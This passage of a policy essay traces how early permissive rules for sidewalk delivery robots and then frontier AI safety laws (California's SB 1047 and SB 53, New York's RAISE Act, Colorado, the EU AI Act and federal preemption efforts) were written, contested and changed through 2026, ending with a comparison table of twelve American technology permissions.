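The stalemate in Congress over self-driving cars did not affect the small robots that carry food along sidewalks. Clemens (2026) points out in *States Should Learn from China on Sidewalk Delivery Robots* that federal vehicle safety law does not cover them, because they travel where people walk. State laws usually call them "personal delivery devices".

Avride's robots in Philadelphia are typical. Each stands just under three feet tall and rolls on four wheels at up to 5 miles an hour, using cameras and radar to find its way, according to *Philly delivery robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder* (Cuffe, 2026). The robot cannot climb stairs, so the customer has to come outside and unlock the lid.

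At first, companies could not be sure that sidewalk delivery robots were legal. Traffic law mostly deals with pedestrians, who are people, and vehicles, which usually have to stay off the sidewalk. A police officer might have treated a robot as an illegal vehicle or as something the law did not cover. Motor vehicle codes did not regulate the robots, as the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) Legislative Tracker* (2021) explains, so any rules had to come from new state laws.

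### How robot makers shaped the state laws

Virginia passed the first of these laws in 2017. FindLaw's *Should Sidewalk Robots Have Legal Rights as Pedestrians?* quotes it as giving a robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Idaho, Wisconsin and Florida followed within months. Starship Technologies, a company started by two founders of Skype, helped write the legislation, according to Quartz's *Four US states already legalized delivery robots*.

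Starship's robots weighed about 45 pounds, while a robot from Marble, a San Francisco rival, weighed more than 80. Virginia's limit was 50 pounds and Florida's was 80, so the laws that legalised Starship's robots kept Marble's off the sidewalk. Few legislators had seen either robot, so they probably did not realise how much the weight limits mattered.

Larger companies then sought to use heavier robots. In 2019 FedEx introduced one that could travel at 10 miles an hour, and Amazon began testing its own. The Minnesota transport department's *Personal Delivery Device White Paper* counted nine state laws and found that FedEx and other robot makers had written most of them. It found only one to 15 deployments in each state at the time.

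FedEx and Amazon both abandoned their delivery robots in October 2022, but the laws they had backed stayed in force. Some states therefore still have weight limits that suit one of the abandoned robots.

According to JD Supra's *Personal Delivery Devices*, the early laws limited a robot's size, weight and speed, and required an operator to monitor it. Many also required $100,000 of liability insurance. Robots generally have to give way to pedestrians. In New Hampshire, they must not "unreasonably interfere with pedestrians or traffic", according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Special Rules for Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers*. The size, weight and speed limits vary widely, as this selection shows.

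| State law | Weight limit | Top speed on sidewalks |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, as passed in 2017 | 50 pounds | 10 mph |
| New Hampshire | 80 pounds | 10 mph |
| Georgia, before 2026 | 500 pounds | 4 mph |
| Pennsylvania, 2020 | 550 pounds | 12 mph |

Most of the states that considered a robot bill passed one. Planetizen's *Are Robots Coming to a Sidewalk Near You?* (2021) counted 32 bills in 27 states since 2017, and 21 states with laws. Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication, counted at least 23 states with laws at the end of 2022. The number is probably a little higher now. Clemens wrote in March 2026 that little had changed since 2021, when most states had done nothing, and Kentucky legislators had only just introduced a bill to create rules.

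### Pennsylvania raises the limits and overrides its cities

Pennsylvania's weight limit for delivery robots is eleven times Virginia's original limit. Pennsylvania's governor let the bill become law without his signature on November 1, 2020, according to OTMA's *PennDOT Adds New Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Definition*. Pittsburgh's transport department was among those that raised concerns about the bill.

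Disabled people in the state already had reason to worry. In 2019, during Starship's trial at the University of Pittsburgh, a student who uses a wheelchair said one of the company's robots had trapped her in the street. It had stopped on a curb cut, the slope that wheelchair users need to get onto the sidewalk. Starship paused the trial and later resumed it, according to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*.

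Curb cuts are a particular problem because the robots also need them. Robots normally stop when they cannot determine how to proceed. This is sensible in the middle of a sidewalk, but a robot stopped on a ramp can strand someone who needs it. Because robots yield by stopping, the usual legal duty to yield does not solve this.

According to the law firm Gawthrop Greenwood, the Pennsylvania law, Act 106, also bars municipalities from regulating the robots on their own sidewalks and streets, except in one way specified in the act. Most states had used the same kind of preemption for ride-hailing. Karina Ricks, who ran Pittsburgh's transport department, told the City Paper that the city was trying to "assert some level of local control nonetheless". In practice, local officials advised PennDOT, the state's transport department, while it wrote its policies.

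According to PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, only PennDOT can approve, suspend or revoke a company's authorisation or attach conditions to it, and each authorisation lasts a year. PennDOT could use expiring authorisations to make companies change their practices, as London's transport authority did with Uber's licences. But a city that objects to the robots can only try to persuade PennDOT to act.

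### San Francisco and Toronto restrict the robots early

San Francisco restricted delivery robots in 2017, the same year that Virginia legalised them. Marble had begun testing deliveries in San Francisco that spring. Norman Yee, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, proposed a ban, and the pedestrian group Walk San Francisco supported him. They argued that sidewalks were for people and that the robots could endanger older and disabled residents.

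In December the board settled on a permit system that came close to a ban. It allowed up to three robots per company and nine citywide, only for testing and only in industrial areas with little foot traffic. The robots could go no faster than 3 miles an hour and had to have a person nearby. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* reported one exception, for the delivery company Postmates' robot, Serve. In 2026 Clemens still listed San Francisco among the cities that had resisted or tightly restricted the robots.

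Toronto's council banned the robots from sidewalks and bike lanes in December 2021. A local company, Tiny Mile, had been running a few of them, and the city's accessibility committee warned that they could be a hazard to people with disabilities. Ontario was planning a ten-year trial that each municipality could choose to join, so the council could refuse. In March 2025 Pennsylvania's transportation department authorised Tiny Mile to operate in Philadelphia.

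San Francisco and Toronto acted when the public was paying little attention to sidewalk robots, as the states had, but with the opposite result. Neither city had many robots or was responding to a serious accident. In state capitals, the robot makers were the organised group and often supplied the draft bill. In the two cities, advocates for pedestrians and disabled residents could reach the officials who made the decision. Those officials also took little political risk by banning the robots, because hardly anyone had used one for a delivery and no company could send thousands of angry customers to a council meeting, as Uber had.

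### Fleets grow and people get hurt

The number of robots rose quickly in 2025. Serve, by then a separate company, had about 100 at the start of the year and announced in December that it had deployed 2,000. Uber Eats, DoorDash and Grubhub made agreements with robot companies, which gave those companies access to millions of customers.

California has no state law on sidewalk robots, so its cities decide whether to allow them. The MnDOT paper found more deployments there than in any other state, so companies evidently did not need a state law to get started. Los Angeles and some of its neighbours let Serve and Coco, another robot company, operate. In September 2025 a man with cerebral palsy said he had collided with a delivery robot in West Hollywood while riding his mobility scooter.

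A worse accident happened the next month in Jersey City, New Jersey. The NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center reports that an Uber Eats robot hit a man cycling in a bike lane, giving him a concussion and a broken collarbone. The robot, made by Avride, appeared to be leaving the scene when a bystander stopped it. By May 2026 the man was planning to sue. New Jersey has no uniform rules for delivery robots, and the centre found it unclear who must act when the robots' safety systems fail.

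Nobody knows how common these accidents are, because companies and cities do not report them consistently. The known injuries are far less serious than the death of Elaine Herzberg or the dragging of the pedestrian in San Francisco, so none of these incidents is likely to force a national debate.

The companies and some cities argue that delivery robots could help disabled people, because their cameras could record broken pavement and blocked curb cuts for cities to fix. In the summer of 2026 Hoboken, next to Jersey City, hired robots specifically to survey its sidewalks for these problems. But the centre found that the delivery trials did not appear to store or share such data, although companies had mentioned this benefit when proposing the trials.

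### Chicago's petition and the pilot's expansion

Chicago allows Coco and Serve to operate under a city pilot programme. In November 2025 hundreds of residents signed a petition asking the city to pause the programme because of safety concerns. Opposition grew again the following summer. On August 31, 2026 a runner filmed a cluster of Coco robots filling the sidewalk in Lincoln Park, on the North Side.

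CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) reported that residents complained about sidewalk traffic jams where pedestrians need room to pass. Coco apologised. In ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), the company blamed a mistake that made several robots change route at once as they left their station in the morning. The explanation is plausible, but it also shows how easily a single error can cause a few robots to block a path.

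The city did not stop the programme. In early December, Serve expanded into Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield on the South Side, an area with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). Chicago's rule has therefore stayed in force through a year of bad publicity. Its hardest test will come when the pilot is due to expire, because it will end unless the city renews or replaces it, without opponents having to repeal anything.

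### Philadelphia's dispute over a dozen robots

Avride began delivering for Uber Eats in central Philadelphia on March 10, 2026, after about a year of testing. Residents soon began kicking the robots, sitting on them and covering them in graffiti. About a dozen robots were in the city at any time, and Avride said in May that each made an average of ten trips a day. That is roughly 120 deliveries a day in a city of 1.6 million people, so the anger cannot have come mainly from crowded sidewalks.

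Much of the opposition seems to concern jobs and public space. Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, regularly stood in front of the robots for a few minutes. Police arrested her for disorderly conduct on October 14. She was protesting the loss of work for human couriers, according to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026). She told CNN she had assumed "I had more rights than the robot did" (Sottile 2026, *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*).

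She was largely right about the sidewalk. The state classes robots as pedestrians but requires them to yield to everyone on foot or on a bicycle in a pedestrian area, according to PennDOT's *Personal Delivery Devices*. That duty does not permit anyone to obstruct a robot deliberately, however, and police do not need a special robot law to make an arrest for disorderly conduct.

A week after the arrest, Avride announced it would also deliver for Grubhub and for Wonder, a chain of food halls. It did not say how many robots it would add or where they would go.

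Philadelphia city council member Jim Harrity proposed a tax on companies that replace workers with delivery robots or driverless vehicles. The money would make up for lost wage tax and help pay for free transit passes. According to WHYY's *Philly council member proposes tax on driverless vehicles, delivery robots* (2026), a company that kept its human workers would owe nothing.

A tax may be one of the few tools the council has, because Act 106 stops it from regulating how the robots operate. The companies could argue that a tax aimed at robots counts as regulation. Even if the tax passed and survived a lawsuit, it would not stop robots from blocking curb cuts.

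### States loosen their laws in 2026

No state appears to have repealed its robot law or narrowed the basic permission, and several have loosened theirs. Clemens reports that Georgia's legislature passed a bill in 2026 to raise the speed limit from 4 miles an hour to 7, and that Tennessee gave the robots all the rights of pedestrians or bicycles.

The most important change for cities was in Louisiana, where the Legislature's *Act 437 (HB 606)* (2026) removed local governments' power to prohibit the robots in the interest of public safety. The act took effect on May 29. Local governments may still regulate the robots, but only in ways consistent with state law.

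Preemption has stopped cities from restricting sidewalk delivery robots in at least two states. Louisiana took away cities' power to do so before any large city had used it much, and Pennsylvania's cities never had it. Cities that did restrict the robots, such as San Francisco and Toronto, were not subject to preemption. Knoxville, Tennessee, and Jackson, Wyoming, have banned them outright, though Tennessee's new law could put Knoxville's ban in doubt. Smaller cities may have looked at their state's law and never tried to restrict the robots.

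State legislators loosened their rules as complaints increased, which neither lock-in nor backlash, the expected outcomes of a permissive early rule, would predict. The most likely reason is that the complaints came mostly from cities, while the companies had spent years dealing with state legislatures. The robots had also not yet drawn a union campaign as large as the Teamsters' campaign against driverless trucks.

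### Whether cities or states should run the experiment

In *Urban Robotics* (2018), Woo, Whittington and Arkin argued against this kind of preemption a year after Virginia's law. In their view, a robot's safety depends on the street as well as the machine, and cities design and pay for the streets. Companies and cities should therefore test a robot and use the evidence to adjust both the robot and the rules. If a state bars cities from making rules, city officials can watch the tests but cannot change the rules in response.

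Clemens also wants rules that improve with experience but worries more about slow adoption. He argues that a patchwork of state laws holds companies back and that Congress should set basic safety standards. His main example is China, where Beijing set up a 225-square-kilometre pilot zone for driverless vehicles, with more detailed standards than most American states have considered. In a city in Shanxi, a less developed province, robots were delivering an average of 2,500 orders a day by 2025 at half the cost of human labour.

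Both of his Chinese examples are city-run programmes, so they support Woo and colleagues' view that cities should be in charge as much as they support his view that governments learn from real deployments. The patchwork complaint is also weaker than it sounds, because a light robot travelling at walking speed can already meet most of the state limits. The differences mainly affect companies that want heavier or faster robots.

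### Britain and Vancouver

Delivery robots spread in Britain without a law specific to them. They run in seven towns and cities, including Leeds, Milton Keynes and Cambridge, according to the pedestrian charity Living Streets. The charity called for a complete ban in October 2026, as London, Nottingham and Stockton-on-Tees prepared to join that list. It said the robots were a dangerous obstacle, especially for blind and disabled people and families with young children.

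Living Streets cited a YouGov poll in which 60% of people said delivery robots should not be on pavements, and four in five thought the robots could cause problems for people who are blind or have limited mobility. According to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026), the charity did not give the poll's sample size or dates. The poll measured people's opinions of the robots, but not how important the issue was to them.

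Deliveroo, which was about to start using Coco's robots in London, replied that such fears fade once people see the machines. Its chief executive, Miki Kuusi, said that in reality "they blend in". Experience in Chicago and Philadelphia casts doubt on that claim, although complaints and kicked robots attract more coverage than uneventful deliveries.

The charity and the government also give different accounts of who approved the robots, though both can be true. Living Streets says the government had no part in the current trials, while the transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that the robots operate in partnership with local councils. The government plans to use a bill now before Parliament to create legal trials. Lightwood said local leaders would decide whether to host one, a choice that Pennsylvania and Louisiana have taken from their cities. He also promised detailed public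 consultation before any permanent rules.

Vancouver shows how a city can use that choice. Its previous council had begun work on a food delivery pilot. After the October 2026 election, a councillor proposed dropping it, citing barriers to access, lost public space and the effect on local jobs. The motion, *Restoring Vancouver's Leadership as an Inclusive, Compassionate and Resilient City* (Maloney, 2026), also proposed changes to bike lanes and building rules, so the robots were hardly the main issue of the campaign. But the city had not yet passed a permanent rule, and the new council needed only a majority vote to end the work.

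## AI safety laws and bills, 2023 to 2026

Arguments about delivery robots have mostly stayed within individual cities, but AI became a national political issue within about four years of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Legislators had begun to regulate particular uses of AI before then, often with votes from both parties.

### Why the parties agreed at first

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, tried to explain this early agreement. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. Of those who replied, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser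 oversight.

The researchers also followed AI measures in three states through hearings and votes. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software might be racially biased, and the bill narrowly passed its committee. Its Republican sponsor then dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias but kept a requirement that the public be able to inspect how it worked. The legislature passed that version unanimously. The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurance companies, helped draft the bill because the software threatened its members' business.

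In 2019, Illinois passed a bipartisan law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would review their interview videos. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring companies to report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 law on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote after a debate about racial discrimination. The next year, a stricter law on facial recognition won some Republican votes when six academics supported it and only two industry witnesses spoke against it.

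Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI was not yet identified with either party, so a bill's sponsors could choose how to describe the problem and which policy area to place it in. The researchers call this "subsystem shopping". Transparency bills that relied on academic witnesses tended to attract support from both parties, while bills about race divided them. Some of the agreement may have been shallow, since Republicans could support a mild rule to avoid a stricter one while Democrats supported the same rule as a first step.

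Only about 2% of the legislators replied to the survey, none of them from California or Texas. The case studies covered only bills that passed, so they are weak evidence about bills that failed because of partisan conflict. But the account fits much of what followed. Transparency laws for AI companies have lasted so far, while a Colorado law about discrimination has not.

### California vetoes SB 1047

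Senate Bill 1047, by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, was the first major attempt by an American state to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed SB 1047, describes what SB 1047 would have required. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Outside auditors would have checked its compliance, and a new state board would have updated the list of models the law covered. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers planned to train a covered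 model.

Developers would have faced penalties if a model killed or injured someone, damaged or stole property, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for repeat offences. For a model trained on $100 million of computing, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat offence.

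OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). Academics who favoured open-source AI, along with smaller companies, largely kept opposing it after Wiener made substantial concessions, according to *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024). The legislature still passed the bill in August 2024.

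Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should act before a major catastrophe.

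### SB 53 asks for transparency instead

Newsom then appointed a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener used its recommendations in a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does certain things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's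 control.

When these companies release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state confidential summaries about models they use internally. Every developer above the computing threshold must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

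SB 53 doesn't set a standard for how safe a model must be, so a company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The incident rule is narrow too. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) only if the theft leads to death or injury.

Legislators had weakened the bill before the final vote. They cut independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. California's technology department will instead make yearly recommendations, so only the legislature can change the thresholds. Another amendment barred cities from regulating frontier models.

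The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, still opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations said they would drop their opposition if legislators changed the bill further. They complained that its revenue threshold would exempt small companies with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. Newsom had made a similar objection to SB 1047, and his own experts had warned against thresholds based on a company's size. He signed SB 53 anyway, so his veto of SB 1047 probably had more to do with that bill's strict duties than with which models it covered.

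Anthropic supported SB 53, partly because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and other leading companies already followed. The law therefore required little change from these companies, just as a rule requiring electronic receipts required little change from ride-hailing companies that already sent them. The law may still prove useful. Anthropic argued that without it, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

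The California Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, but the final vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, required them to write safety plans, and barred them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

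City & State (2025), which covers New York politics, reported that the American Innovators Network had sent legislators a memo against the bill. The network represents AI start-ups and venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz. After the vote, the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) said the act and other new bills would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI".

These groups then turned to Governor Kathy Hochul, who had until the end of the year to decide. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their spending on the RAISE Act and similar bills. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one campaign group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in the state that year.

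In December Hochul crossed out the bill's text and proposed language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The bill's sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, blamed pressure from large technology companies, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. Bores was running for Congress, and in the same week a pro-AI political action committee, Leading the Future, began advertising against him.

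Hochul signed the act on December 19 after negotiating changes with legislators. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Tech:NYC this time welcomed the act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut the penalties by 90% and replaced the computing-cost test with California's revenue threshold.

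| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Those above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Those with over $100 million in computing costs | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duty | Take safety measures, pass audits, release no unreasonably risky model | Publish and follow a safety framework | Write a safety plan, release no unreasonably risky model | Publish and follow a safety framework |
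| Deadline to report incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's RAISE Act passed in open votes and lost its strictest parts in negotiations with Governor Hochul, where Culpepper would expect companies to have the most influence. Lobbying may not be the whole explanation, because Hochul had a ready-made alternative in California's SB 53 and there is a reasonable case for two large states having similar rules.

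New York's final law is still stricter than California's in some ways. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new state office at least every two years and help fund the office. Wiley says the office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements. California's motor vehicle department used this kind of delegated authority to tighten its rules for self-driving cars. But New York's office seems to have power mainly over what companies disclose, so it probably could not stop them from releasing a model. Companies that only use or build on other developers' models are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

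### Colorado and the European Union postpone stricter rules

Colorado and the European Union adopted broader AI laws in 2024, covering ordinary businesses as well as the companies that build the largest models. Colorado's act required anyone who developed or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

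Legislators could not agree on changes, so in August 2025 they moved the 2024 act's start date to June 30, 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and focuses on telling people when AI has helped make an important decision about them.

Jacobson and colleagues would expect a law about discrimination to divide the parties. But Democrats controlled Colorado's legislature and governorship throughout, so partisan conflict cannot fully explain what happened. Businesses objected to the cost, and the governor had doubts.

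The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Its high-risk rules cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing. Companies that supply these systems must manage their risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the rules until December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

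The EU kept its rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The strictest of these generally cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Only a few companies build such models, and the leading ones already published safety documents. The high-risk rules would affect many thousands of employers, banks and public bodies, most of which had done little to prepare. How many organisations a rule covers may therefore matter as much as how strict it is.

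### Attempts to override the states

AI companies and their allies in Washington meanwhile tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years. The RAISE Act's sponsors called this "abdication" in a statement on the New York State Senate's website. On July 1 the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

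Senators agreed about AI less than the vote suggests. A compromise on a shorter ban had just collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass a ban, voted to remove it. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht points out that groups with little in common, such as unions and child safety campaigners, can easily unite against a ban that threatens laws they each support. He expects them to find it much harder to agree on what a new law should contain.

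Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money, and criticised Colorado's act by name.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, writes that experts dispute whether this one is legal and that even its supporters see it as a stopgap until Congress acts. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Congress had still not passed a preemption law by the November 2026 elections, so SB 53 remains in force.

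The states have so far kept more power over AI than most American cities kept over ride-hailing. A state legislature can override its cities with an ordinary majority, and most did so on ride-hailing within a few years of Uber's arrival. In Congress, opponents of preemption have only needed to block a bill, as they did with self-driving cars.

### Government access to new models

Without a new law, the federal government has taken stronger action against AI companies than any state has. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

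But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these actions amount to licensing in practice.

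Under SB 1047, California's attorney general would have had to go to court to stop a company from releasing a model, but the Commerce Department did not have to. It is also unclear how officials decide which models to hold back. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. The next president could end the framework alone, just as Arizona's governor could have cancelled his order on self-driving cars.

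### Whether voters now care about AI

How much public attention AI gets depends on the measure. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but almost none named it as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polls up to July 2026.

Leicht thinks polls like Gallup's understate AI's importance to voters, because people worried about AI may name jobs, inequality or the power of large companies instead. This is plausible, since Gallup records the problem people name and not what they think causes it. But his claim is hard to test, because if nearly any economic worry can count as a worry about AI, no poll could show that voters do not care about AI.

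On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided local ballot measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. CNBC counted 41 measures, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

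These votes show that a dispute connected with AI can bring people to the polls. They are weaker evidence of support for AI safety laws, because opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The towns were also not typical, because measures usually reach the ballot only where people are already arguing about a project.

Attention to the risks of AI itself rose in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on these risks, described a surge of public attention in its newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Gallup's results end in July, so they don't show whether the surge changed voters' priorities. Unlike most focusing events, the resignation warned of harm but did not cause any.

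Political spending has also grown. Leading the Future started with $100 million, much of it from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Donors would be unlikely to give so much unless they expected AI to matter in elections.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, the month Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a far stricter bill than SB 1047. It would ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

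The libertarian magazine Reason argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that Sanders' bill goes much further than its name implies. SB 1047 would have let a company build a more powerful model if it took reasonable steps to prevent disaster. Sanders' bill would ban any system that met its definition, whatever the company's safety plan, so its reach depends heavily on how Congress words the list of precursor traits.

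The bill has not become law and will expire when the current Congress ends in January. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Sanders again urged a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December, calling AI a "national emergency", according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). Democrats will control the House from January, but a ban would also have to pass the Senate and get President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

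## Which early rules lasted, and why

Laws on frontier AI are too new to show whether early rules last, since California's is little more than a year old. Rules for ride-hailing, drones, self-driving cars and delivery robots are older. The table lists 12 American rules that each let one of these technologies operate with few conditions. The years run from the first rule to the earliest change listed beside it.

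| Rule | Began | What raised salience | What changed | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing, California | 2013 | Fight over drivers' status, 2019–20 | Pay guarantee, 2020; right to unionise, 2025 | 7 | Duties added |
| Ride-hailing, Colorado | 2014 | Assaults on passengers | Duty to investigate complaints, 2026 | 12 | Duties added |
| Ride-hailing, Seattle | 2014 | Drivers' pay | Statewide minimum pay, 2022 | 8 | Duties added |
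| Ride-hailing, Massachusetts | By 2017 | Drivers' pay and status | Minimum pay and bargaining rights, 2024 | 7 or more | Duties added |
| Ride-hailing, Illinois | By 2017 | Campaign for a drivers' union | Bargaining rights, 2026 | 9 or more | Duties added |
| Ride-hailing, New York City | 2015 | Falling pay, traffic, drivers' suicides | Pause on new licences and minimum pay, 2018 | 3 | Narrowed |
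| Hobby drones, federal | 2012 | Reported near misses, security fears | Repeal of the exemption, 2018 | 6 | Reversed |
| Self-driving cars, California | 2012 | Cruise in San Francisco, 2023 | Emergency duties, 2024; safety case, 2026 | 12 | Duties added |
| Self-driving cars, Arizona | 2015 | Death of Elaine Herzberg, 2018 | Permission moved into statute, 2021 | 6 | Kept |
| Self-driving cars, Texas | 2017 | Complaints in Austin, 2023 | State authorisation, 2025 | 8 | Duties added |
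| Sidewalk robots, Pennsylvania | 2020 | Dispute in Philadelphia, 2026 | Nothing | – | Kept |
| Sidewalk robots, Chicago | By 2025 | Petition and viral video, 2025–26 | Nothing | – | Kept |

Lawmakers kept three of these permissions as they were, added duties to seven, narrowed one and reversed one. Two of these classifications are debatable. New York City's first rule was its 2015 decision to leave licences unlimited, and its later pause on new licences let every licensed driver carry on, so it could count as a permission with added duties. California's rule for self-driving cars could count as narrowed, because the state has barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, though the order applies only to Waymo. However those two are classified, at least nine of the 12 permissions survived without being narrowed, and Congress repealed one.

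The list leaves out rules that began as restrictions, such as the federal ban on commercial drone flights and San Francisco's limit on delivery robots. It also leaves out Britain, where the pattern is the same. Uber still operates in London and hobbyists still fly drones, but both face more conditions than before.

### How the two predictions did

Lock-in predicts that a permission will survive even a serious accident, perhaps with new duties attached. Most cases in the table fit that prediction. Arizona kept its rule after a pedestrian's death, and Uber and Lyft kept their permissions in every state listed, through lawsuits, ballot measures and a change in California's employment law. In at least five of the seven cases with new duties, the companies got something in return, such as lower insurance requirements in California.

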